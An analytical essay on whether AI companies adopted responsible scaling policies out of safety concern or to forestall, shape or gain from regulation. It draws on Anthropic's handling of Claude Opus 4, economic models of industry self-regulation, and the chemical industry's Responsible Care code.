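# Regulatory and competitive motives for AI companies' scaling policies

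## What are scaling policies, and which motives are in dispute?

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and which safeguards it must have in place before it builds or releases a model with those abilities. In the industry, "scaling" means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these policies, and observers disagree about why the companies adopted them. Some credit founders and researchers who feared what the technology might do. Others think the companies wanted to hold off or shape regulation, be on good terms with governments, and attract staff, customers and investment.

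### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025, shows how such a policy works. The company's policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger protection. One of these, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches this threshold when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background.

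Below the threshold, a model needs only Anthropic's baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). At the threshold, it needs ASL-3 protections, which guard against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by non-state attackers. If Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it.

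Anthropic ran a controlled trial to measure how much Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet access, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at Deloitte, the consultancy, marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that the control group averaged 25% and the people using Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less was acceptable and that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk.

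So the trial result fell inside the acceptable range, and every participant also made at least one critical error. Other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 mark at which Anthropic would count the threshold as reached. On a set of 33 questions about weapons, it outperformed experts on 17, far short of the mark of 27. Anthropic decided that the trial result was too close to the edge of the acceptable range to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

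It therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3, though Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections. Automated filters now screened what users typed and what the model wrote for help with CBRN weapons, and Anthropic offered bounties to people who found ways round them. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit makes theft easier to catch. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

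The outcome depended much on judgement, and a company in more of a hurry could have declared the model clear on the same 2.53 figure. Anthropic called written exercises of this kind much weaker proxies for real attacks, and in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined whether such tests measure the danger at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an outside review of the first two policies, had already objected to phrases such as a "substantial" increase in risk, which reasonable people will read differently and which a developer has an incentive to read in its own favour. This looseness is one reason motive matters, because when a policy's text doesn't settle what a company will do, much depends on what the company wanted from the policy.

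### The first three policies and their common source

The basic design came from outside the companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. According to METR, a good policy specifies which observations would indicate that further scaling is unsafe and which protections current models need. It also provides for tests that catch warning signs early, commits the developer to pause if protections fall behind, and lets outsiders check that all this happens. METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

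Anthropic had published its scaling policy a week earlier, on 19 September, with advice from METR. Anthropic (2023) modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and meant them to address catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

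OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, committed the company to rating each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the model's capacity to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or below. The "high" level for weapons closely resembles Anthropic's later CBRN-3, since it includes meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field.

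Google DeepMind was the third company to publish a scaling policy, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels" in four domains and early-warning tests that would alert the company before a model reached one. It was less specific about the company's response, which would be to apply a mitigation plan that took account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks". The company expected to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

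The companies' own acknowledgements hint at the dispute over motive, as they show that both safety researchers and governments played a part from the start. Anthropic wrote that it had followed the spirit of METR's framework and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' responsible scaling policies, and presented its framework as a further way of meeting the voluntary commitments that it and other leading AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Dragan and colleagues presented their framework as following "Responsible Capability Scaling", the term British officials used when they asked companies for such policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

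Publishing a scaling policy is no longer entirely voluntary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including those of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A company that publishes such a document today may simply be obeying the law, but that doesn't explain why three companies published one before they had to.

### Conviction, and four other motives

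One account credits scaling policies to people worried about AI safety. Researchers who took AI catastrophe seriously wanted a rule that would stop development if danger appeared and let it continue otherwise, so that both worried and unworried colleagues could support it. They designed the rule, in METR's words, as "a first step safety-concerned labs could take themselves", and did not write it for policymakers. People with the same fears held senior posts at the companies and adopted it. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said that terrorists or states might use models to create bioweapons, or that models might cause destruction on their own. Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, gave a similar reason in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science." The commitments also appeared to put companies at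 a disadvantage, since a company that promises to stop may have to do so while its competitors continue. The Opus 4 decision fits this account well, because Anthropic took on the burden of stronger safeguards before its tests had shown that it had to.

The rival account contains four motives, and it helps to keep them apart because they predict different behaviour.

Forestalling means adopting voluntary rules so that binding ones become less likely or weaker. The company wants legislators to conclude from the policy that the industry is managing the problem itself, and to turn to other issues. Economists have studied this pattern in older industries.

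Shaping means adopting a policy so that the eventual law resembles it. Anthropic has been open about this aim. In the 2025 version of its policy, it said it hoped to provide a prototype for other companies and "potentially, inform regulators about possible best practices", and that it wanted its approach to be "exportable".

A company may also want access to policymakers, invitations from them, and a reputation among them as the responsible firm. It can have this motive whatever its view of legislation. For instance, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) describes the company's deployment rule and preparedness team as part of its account of promises kept.

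The remaining motive is to compete for employees, customers and investors. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company that has committed to a scaling policy, cautious corporate customers may prefer to buy from one, and investors may see less chance of a ruinous accident. The policy only works this way if it is a costly signal, an act that a careless company would find too expensive to copy. The Federation of American Scientists used that phrase for the pause commitment and for OpenAI's promise to test its models in their most dangerous form.

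People often confuse forestalling regulation with shaping it, and the same document can serve both aims. They differ in what the company would count as success. Suppose a new law required every large developer to write a scaling policy and follow it. A company trying to forestall regulation would have lost something, because it could no longer revise its policy at will, while a company trying to shape regulation would have succeeded, because its rivals would now bear a burden it had already accepted. Some companies will prefer no law at all but, failing that, want one that resembles what they already do. Only their conduct towards actual bills will show that order of preference.

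Shaping regulation is also compatible with sincere concern about safety, whereas forestalling it mostly is not. METR hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a testbed for later regulation and expected outsiders to demand higher standards than the companies had set for themselves. Someone who believes that AI could kill thousands of people has good reason to want good laws and to offer a draft. But that draft might serve the interests of the company that wrote it better than those of the public, which is why companies are accused of regulatory capture. Evidence that a company wanted to influence the law is therefore weak evidence against the safety account unless we know which way the company pushed.

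A company can have several motives for a scaling policy at once. The researcher who drafts the thresholds, the lobbyist who takes the document to a ministry and the recruiter who mentions it to a candidate can each value it for a different reason, and the chief executive can share all of them. Anthropic's 2025 text gives several purposes in two sentences, from internal operating procedure to guidance for regulators. The useful question is whether the company would have adopted the policy, at that time and in that form, without a given motive. If two motives would each have been enough, the answer is yes for both, and no amount of evidence will identify a single "real" reason.

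### Motives and effects

A scaling policy can delay a law even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists warned that preparedness frameworks "might reduce the urgency for government intervention", because regulation seems less necessary when companies look careful. This claim about effects would hold even if everyone who wrote the frameworks had hoped for strict legislation, so critics who cite it as proof of the companies' intentions need further evidence.

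An organization can see that scaling policies might have an effect without wanting that effect, as METR evidently did. Some readers of its original page worried that people would take scaling policies for a good substitute for regulation. On 26 October 2023, METR edited the page to state that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and that it does not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future". Someone who learns that a policy is delaying laws and says nothing begins to look content with the delay, but being content with it afterward is not a reason for having written the policy.

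A company could also publish a policy in the hope of avoiding a statute, and legislators could then use the policy as a model for one. The company's success or failure would tell us little about what it had hoped for.

### What could count as evidence

Private records such as emails, board minutes and early drafts with comments would be the best evidence of companies' motives. They can show what people said to each other without an outside audience, though even then a manager may present a safety measure to sceptical colleagues as good public relations, or a public relations measure as good for safety. Very few such records about scaling policies are public.

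Public statements about motives are plentiful but need careful reading. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission for the British government, Anthropic agreed that such protocols were key to managing risk, added that it would like all frontier developers to adopt them, and wrote that "this motivated" the publication of its own. "This" could refer to the danger, the wish to set an example, or both. The government had just asked for such policies, so explaining the motive was also a bid for standing. Such statements show which reasons a company was willing to acknowledge, and they are stronger evidence when making them harms the company's interests.

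Timing can show that an outside event affected a decision. Google DeepMind published its framework a week before an international AI summit in Seoul, where it planned to discuss the framework, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk write, hoped that the company had been rushing to meet that date, since this would explain why the document was so thin. The guess is reasonable, but a deadline explains much less about why the company began writing the framework than about why it published in May. There was also nearly always a summit or a bill approaching in 2023 and 2024, so a policy released in those years could easily have coincided with one by chance.

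A policy's content is also evidence of its motive. A policy written for show would probably have vague thresholds and no painful commitments, while one meant to bind the company would include tests the company could fail. But vagueness could also have an innocent explanation, because the science of testing for these dangers was new. Anthropic compared its own first effort to "building the airplane while flying it".

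What a company does when its policy becomes burdensome is harder to fake. Opus 4 is again an example, with evidence on both sides. Anthropic applied safeguards it might not have needed. Yet in 2023 it had also promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 appeared did not do so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By March 2025 the company had specified weapons and research capabilities beyond ASL-3, but it had left most of the matching safeguards to a future update. The comprehensive rewrite that took effect in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) raises the same issue on a larger scale. Such conduct is still uncertain evidence of motive, since a company may abandon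 a sincere promise under pressure or keep one only because breaking it would be embarrassing.

Most of the public record is the weaker kinds of evidence, and most of it comes from interested parties. The companies want to sell products and influence laws. METR developed the idea, advised Anthropic on its policy and wanted other developers to follow. Many of the critics are campaigning for regulation and benefit if voluntary policies look hollow. Their statements may all still be true, but a company's claim that it wanted regulation is much more informative once it can be checked against the company's position on an actual bill.

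## Why would a company regulate itself before the state does?

By the early 2000s many companies had begun to cut pollution that the law still allowed. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the economist Thomas Lyon remarked that this sudden turn to cooperation "seems strange, if not downright suspicious". One innocent explanation was that pollution is a sign of wasteful production, so a firm that cleans up also saves money. Lyon and several co-authors had worked out a different explanation, the forestalling motive, in which companies restrain themselves to prevent a law from being passed. Their models help to show when a company would find this worth doing.

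### The cost of getting a law passed

People who want a law have to learn about the problem, find each other, raise money and lobby, usually against companies that are already organised. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model around this effort. The companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides, based on what the companies have done, whether a campaign for a law is worth the effort. If it campaigns, both sides work to influence the law. The companies anticipate all this when they choose how far to restrain themselves.

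Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 60 to the public, and that a campaign for it would cost 25 and be sure to succeed. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and comes out 35 ahead. If the companies first adopt a voluntary measure that gives the public 36 of the 60, a law would add only 24, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The public ends up with 36 instead of 35, and the companies give up much less than the law would have taken.

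How much the companies offer depends on the cost of the campaign. If a campaign costs 70, nobody will mount one for a law worth 60, and the companies have no reason to act. If it costs 5, they would have to give the public at least 55 to prevent it, and they may prefer to risk the law. So we should expect this kind of self-regulation mostly when a law is a real possibility but would be expensive to campaign for.

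Maxwell and colleagues compare self-regulation to an established firm keeping a competitor out of its market. The firm normally deters entry by making the newcomer worse off, for instance by building a factory large enough to flood the market. Companies that regulate themselves instead make their opponent, the public, better off. The public would benefit from the voluntary measure even if it still campaigned for a law, but it stays out of politics because a law would now add less.

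In this model the public never does worse than it would have done by campaigning, but this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the public can tell how much the voluntary measure is worth. If it believes it has received 36 but has actually received 10, it doesn't campaign and ends up 25 worse off than if it had. The second is that the companies keep to the measure. If they drop it after the campaigners disband, the campaigners have to organise again, perhaps after the newspapers have lost interest. Both assumptions look doubtful for scaling policies, since outsiders can't easily judge a company's tests and the company can rewrite its policy.

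Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that companies reduced their toxic releases as membership rose. This fits the model, but people who join conservation groups can do more than campaign for laws. Innes and Sam (2008) list other reasons for a company to act voluntarily, including fear of boycotts, fear of liability, the hope of fewer inspections and the wish for rules that would burden its rivals. Several of these could also explain the link between membership and lower releases.

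### When a voluntary policy pays

A company can lower its expected costs by regulating itself if doing so makes a costly law less likely. Suppose a law would cost the company 100, and a voluntary policy would cost it 20 whether or not the law passes. If the policy reduces the chance of a law from 50% to 20%, the expected cost of the law falls from 50 to 20. Adding the 20 for the policy brings the total to 40, which is still less than 50, so the company adopts the policy.

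If the threat is smaller to begin with, the answer changes. Say the chance of a law is 20% and the policy would cut it to 10%. The expected cost rises from 20 to 30, and the company doesn't adopt, even though the policy would halve the chance of a law. What counts is the fall in percentage points. In symbols, the company adopts if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the chance of a law without the policy, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the cost of the law to the company and c is the cost of the policy. With L at 100 and c at 20, the policy has to take more than 20 points off the chance of a law.

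A cheaper policy passes this test more easily. A policy that cost 5 would be worth adopting even if it only cut the chance of a law from 20% to 10%. A company that only wants to forestall a law therefore looks for the least expensive document that legislators will accept. If the policy's cost recurs, the company also has reason to redo the calculation. Suppose an election lowers the chance of a law to 5% with the policy and 10% without it. The expected cost would then be 25 if the company keeps the policy and 10 if it drops it.

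A law applies to the whole industry, so each company's risk also depends on what the others do. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry often bears the cost of a failure to self-regulate, rather than the firm responsible. Suppose three companies face a 50% chance of a law that would cost each of them 100, and each can adopt a policy that costs it 20 and lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. If all three adopt, the chance falls to 20% and each expects to lose 40, including the cost of its policy, instead of 50. But any one of them could then reduce its expected loss to 30 by dropping its policy, because it would save 20 while the chance of a law rose only to 30%. A company that adopted alone would expect to lose 60.

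This makes forestalling regulation a weaker explanation for the first company to adopt a policy than for later ones. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it may have expected other companies to follow, hoped that its example alone would impress legislators, or wanted the policy for some other reason.

Suppose the company's leaders also value the policy at 15 for its own sake, because they fear an accident or because it helps them hire. If the policy lowers the chance of a law from 20% to 10%, it saves the company 10. Neither benefit alone covers the policy's cost of 20, but together they do. A company could therefore need both its own belief in a policy and its fear of regulation to adopt it, in which case evidence of only one motive would not fully explain the decision.

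### When the law comes anyway

A company may gain by moving first even if it expects a law regardless of what it does. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market in which one firm sells a better version of a product than the other and a regulator sets a minimum standard. If the firm with the better product can commit to its level of quality before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard, and society as a whole is worse off.

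In rough terms, a strict minimum quality standard forces the worse firm to improve, and the better firm may improve too, to stay ahead. If the better firm has already committed to a quality level, the regulator can no longer get that second improvement and has less reason to be strict. The better firm may also win public praise for its leadership. Lutz and colleagues warn that long delays after a legislature calls for rules give the firm time to make that commitment.

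The model only partly fits scaling policies. It depends on a commitment that the firm can't easily undo, but AI companies have kept the right to revise theirs. It also concerns quality that customers can see and pay for, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be customers. Still, it shows how a company can sincerely welcome a law that it helped to weaken.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper, models boycotts as well as regulators. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A delay of a few years may be tolerable in an industry whose products change slowly, but in AI it could mean that a law arrives several generations of models late.

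Governments sometimes want voluntary arrangements themselves. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered schemes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon argued that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. In that case the companies haven't forestalled the tax, because it was never going to pass. Whether the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 forestalled regulation likewise depends on what Congress would otherwise have done.

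### Do people stop asking for a law?

All of this assumes that voluntary action reduces the demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments that measured how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies took voluntary steps to protect the environment. Audubon, the American bird conservation society, helped them study the activists.

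Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. This is striking for the activists, because one might expect environmental campaigners to see through a modest offer. The result for officials matters because they have more direct influence over what governments do. Malhotra and colleagues observed the effects most strongly when every company in an industry had joined, which gives a company that wants to forestall a law a reason to recruit its competitors. A company worried about safety also has a reason to recruit them, so either motive would explain Anthropic's wish for all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

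Malhotra, writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), described self-regulation as a way for companies to signal that they are solving a problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. His example was stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply and may help keep the government from imposing a tax.

The experiments are good evidence that forestalling can work, though they measured what people said they wanted rather than whether bills were defeated. They also concerned the environment, on which most people already had opinions. AI may be different, because a company that publishes a document about engineered pandemics may alert many readers to a danger they had never thought of, and some of them may then want a law. Experiments on pollution can't show whether scaling policies calmed people or alarmed them.

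### The chemical industry's code

The best-studied voluntary code is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's main trade association, created in October 1989. The American public had lost confidence in chemical companies during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People didn't distinguish much between companies, so careful companies suffered for the failings of careless ones.

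Jennifer Nash, who has studied self-regulatory codes, observed that they emerge in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. We would expect to find them there if companies adopt them to forestall regulation. The association behind Responsible Care was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Its stated aims for the code were to improve members' environmental and safety performance and, by doing so, the public's opinion of them.

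Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide what results to aim for. For example, one code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large the reduction should be. A company could have complied by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify their reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

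King and Lenox wanted to know who joined and whether members then polluted less. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

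Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as were firms that did most of their business in chemicals. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and acting could be worthwhile for a company as large as Du Pont even if others did nothing. But members also tended to pollute more than comparable firms and to work in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted this, partly because such firms had more to gain from the protection membership offered against lawsuits and official scrutiny.

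They found no evidence that membership had made firms improve faster. Without sanctions, they argued, a code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. This works for as long as outsiders can't tell how members behave. However, the study measured only toxic emissions, while the codes also covered matters such as worker safety and emergency planning. Some of the benefits may also have spread to non-members, for example through suppliers whom members had trained, and comparing the two groups would miss these.

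The programme later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, acknowledged the argument that Responsible Care had begun as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation", but thought it remarkable that the programme had come to include compulsory auditing. King later came to a more favourable view. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he described later research finding that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. He also reported that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.

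So a code that companies adopted partly in self-defence seems to have done little at first and more after they tightened it. Its early weakness doesn't prove that its founders were insincere, since a company that wanted a cleaner industry could still have belonged to an association that wouldn't punish anyone. Scaling policies resemble the code most where a company sets its own targets and grades its own work. They resemble it less where they specify a capability and what the company must do once a model reaches it, because outsiders can then hold the company to a specific commitment.

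### When voluntary practice becomes law

Voluntary rules can also lead to binding ones. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations. These later became the basis for the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules. He expects AI to follow a similar path, from individual companies' policies to joint commitments, then to accepted good practice and, if that isn't enough, to law.

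Wildeford doesn't name a particular rule that went from company practice to law, so the example illustrates how this could happen but is weaker evidence of how often it does. The mechanism is still plausible, because legislators writing rules for a new technology don't know which ones will work, and they can copy a practice that companies already follow. An existing practice also weakens the companies' usual complaint that compliance is impossible.

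Courts can use voluntary practices to judge negligence even without a new law. Judges often ask what similar companies normally do, and a common safety practice can become the standard of reasonable care. King and Lenox noted that a chemical company could also point to Responsible Care as proof that it hadn't been negligent. A widely adopted scaling policy might therefore protect companies that follow it from liability and expose those that don't, including a company that published one and then ignored it.

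Private rules can support public enforcement too. The American nuclear industry sets standards through its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to King and Lenox, the Institute twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. That arrangement depended on the regulator having the power to close a plant.

Wildeford doubts that AI can rely on the slow version of this process. Aviation had decades to turn practice into law, and its accidents, though terrible, left people alive to learn from them. He also points out that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time.

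### What forestalling predicts about AI companies

If AI companies adopted scaling policies in order to forestall regulation, their conduct should show four things:

1. They adopt policies when the chance of a costly law rises, and show little interest when it is low.
2. They choose terms that cost them much less than the law would, that they can revise on their own and that outsiders can't easily check.
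3. They point to the policies when they argue that a law is unnecessary or should be weaker.
4. They weaken the policies when the threat of a law recedes, even if the danger from their models has not.

A company that sincerely feared its own technology would often also act when the threat of regulation rose, because a model that seems able to help with weapons gives both companies and governments a reason to act. Timing separates the two motives only when the threat of regulation changes for reasons unrelated to the models, such as after an election or a governor's veto. If a company's policy follows those events rather than the abilities of its models, forestalling regulation becomes the better explanation.

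A sincere company might also want terms that are cheap to follow and easy to revise, since it has no reason to waste money and nobody in 2023 knew how to write reliable tests for these dangers. But it should be as willing to tighten its policy as to loosen it, and it should let outsiders check its work, since it would want to know if its safeguards were failing. Such checks would hurt a company that uses its policy as a smoke screen. Resisting them is therefore stronger evidence of insincerity than including a clause that allows revision, although a company may have legitimate secrets to protect.

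When a company uses its policy to argue against law, its behavior is harder to reconcile with sincere concern. A worried company can oppose a badly written bill, but it has much less reason to claim that its own policy makes a law unnecessary, because it knows that the policy doesn't bind its competitors or even its own future managers. Some leaders may honestly believe that any likely law would do more harm than good, perhaps by writing crude tests into statute. One would then expect them to say what kind of law they would accept and to support it if someone proposed it.

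Weakening a commitment is harder to interpret. Wildeford recounts how Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance after its employees protested in 2018 about Project Maven, a military contract. In 2025 Google removed the promise, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation. The pressure came from employees rather than legislators, so this isn't a clear case of forestalling regulation. But the protest had faded and the world had also changed, and either could explain the removal. A sincere AI company might likewise give up a commitment because its rivals had raced ahead or because a test had turned out to measure nothing useful.

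We would learn more about a company's motives if it kept or strengthened an expensive commitment while the threat of a law was falling, because a wish to forestall regulation wouldn't be enough to explain that. Even then, the company might be trying to prevent a later law. Wildeford notes that a government may decide to act after all if it sees companies going back on their promises.

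## What did the policies' authors say they wanted from governments?

In the autumn of 2023, the people who designed scaling policies said that they wanted governments to regulate AI and that their policies would help. A company hoping to forestall regulation could have said the same, since it is easy to welcome a good law that nobody has written yet. But the timing of these statements shows which aims the designers declared before they knew how the politics would turn out.

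### METR's testbed

METR was already thinking about laws in September 2023, when it called voluntary policies a testbed for methods that later rules could use. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the results, and that companies would work out the practical details by running the tests. Regulators could then borrow the methods and hire the people who had used them. METR said that industry standards, outside audits, national laws, and even treaties and sanctions might follow.

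METR also gave companies a role in bringing about these laws. It suggested that a policy could let a company keep scaling if its rivals' work had become unacceptably dangerous, but only after the company had exhausted its other options, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. These conditions would be hard to explain if the document were meant to prevent regulation.

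METR made its firmest statement on the subject, that it didn't intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, only in its edit of 26 October. In the more enthusiastic September version, METR called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and said that it wanted them not to burden companies unduly or prevent safe development. In October it also softened its claim that a company's adoption of a policy "should be" a reliable signal to outsiders, changing the wording to "should ideally be". The changes show that METR took its readers' objections seriously, but they don't show how much anyone there had thought about the problem in September.

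The same edit contains METR's remark that it hadn't designed the policies for policymakers. By then, some policymakers had already taken up the idea. When METR mentioned the parties it had been consulting, it referred readers to statements on responsible scaling by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. METR may well have written for companies first, but it knew officials were interested.

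### Why Christiano expected laws to become easier

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design, made the argument more fully in 2023. He thought that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately. He thought voluntary policies couldn't replace regulation, because some companies wouldn't adopt them and nobody would properly oversee the companies that did. But he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely.

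A published policy gives critics something specific to challenge and shows officials what companies can already do. Someone who proposes that every developer test whether its models could help make bioweapons can point to a company that runs such tests. The policy also makes it more respectable to think that AI might need serious precautions, because a company that builds the technology has said so. And the company gains the procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation would require.

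Christiano wrote that he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder. His disagreement with the critics was therefore largely about whether they would. He said he wasn't an expert on policy, and relied on his impression that people who knew more about it broadly agreed with him. He had also mostly seen people propose voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action rather than more.

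A voluntary policy can't take the place of a law that a legislature wasn't going to pass, but it might persuade a legislature that is about to require licences for AI developers to wait. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on voluntary environmental programmes are a reason to take this second possibility seriously.

### Amodei's prototype

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to governments about his company's policy at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. According to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He didn't want legislators to copy Anthropic's policy word for word, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He hoped that companies would improve on the general idea and that governments would turn "the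 best elements of each" policy into rules for testing and auditing.

Amodei also wanted a "race to the top", in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas. Governments were only part of his audience, since he described the months that he and a co-founder had put into the policy as a signal to Anthropic's employees. But he was very open about wanting to influence the law.

Amodei's hopes differed a little from METR's. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than the companies had set for themselves, while Amodei pictured governments choosing from what companies had written, and he wanted to manage the risks "without unduly disrupting the benefits". The two views are compatible, and he did ask for accountability and oversight. Still, a company that supplies the prototype for a law has less to change when the law passes, and it has a good chance of persuading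 legislators that its own approach is the practical one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind linked their policies to requests that governments had already made. This is evidence that both companies wanted to be seen to respond, but it doesn't amount to a declaration like Amodei's, because a company can answer a government's request while hoping it will ask for nothing more.

Anthropic later counted OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks among the successes of its own policy, which it said had encouraged them "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Even if Anthropic's example did prompt them, the two companies may not have shared its reasons for writing a policy.

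### The safety advocates' objection

Some of the sharpest criticism in 2023 came from people at least as worried about AI as the policies' authors. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (2023) that governments should manage catastrophic risks, because society wouldn't leave a nuclear facility or a laboratory full of dangerous viruses to a technology executive's judgement. He saw nothing wrong in principle with voluntary commitments, but feared that companies would use them to justify keeping governments out.

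Wasil also predicted that companies would break their promises. Suppose a test shows that Company A's model is dangerous, and the company needs two years to learn how to control it. If Company B is only two months behind, Company A will feel pressure to carry on anyway. Wasil pointed out that both METR's parent organisation and Anthropic had written exceptions for cases like this. METR had meant its exception to stop careless companies from overtaking careful ones, but Wasil saw it as an admission that companies wouldn't keep the promise. He wanted a global limit on the computing power used to develop AI, a licensing agency that could forbid a company to build or release a model, or an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programmes.

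Simeon Campos, another advocate of stricter rules, compared the policies with established risk management standards and found them badly underspecified. He thought the word "responsible" would mislead policymakers into believing that companies had the risk under control. He argued that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name for a policy that left a 1% chance of catastrophe. Christiano granted that it was reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction wasn't acting responsibly, and that the name might be wrong.

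Two people who worked on AI safety discussed the name "responsible scaling policy" in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue from 2023. One objected that the name implied that a company could scale responsibly and should normally keep scaling. This speaker preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", and the other agreed that it was better. A legislator would have understood from that name that the companies expected they might have to stop.

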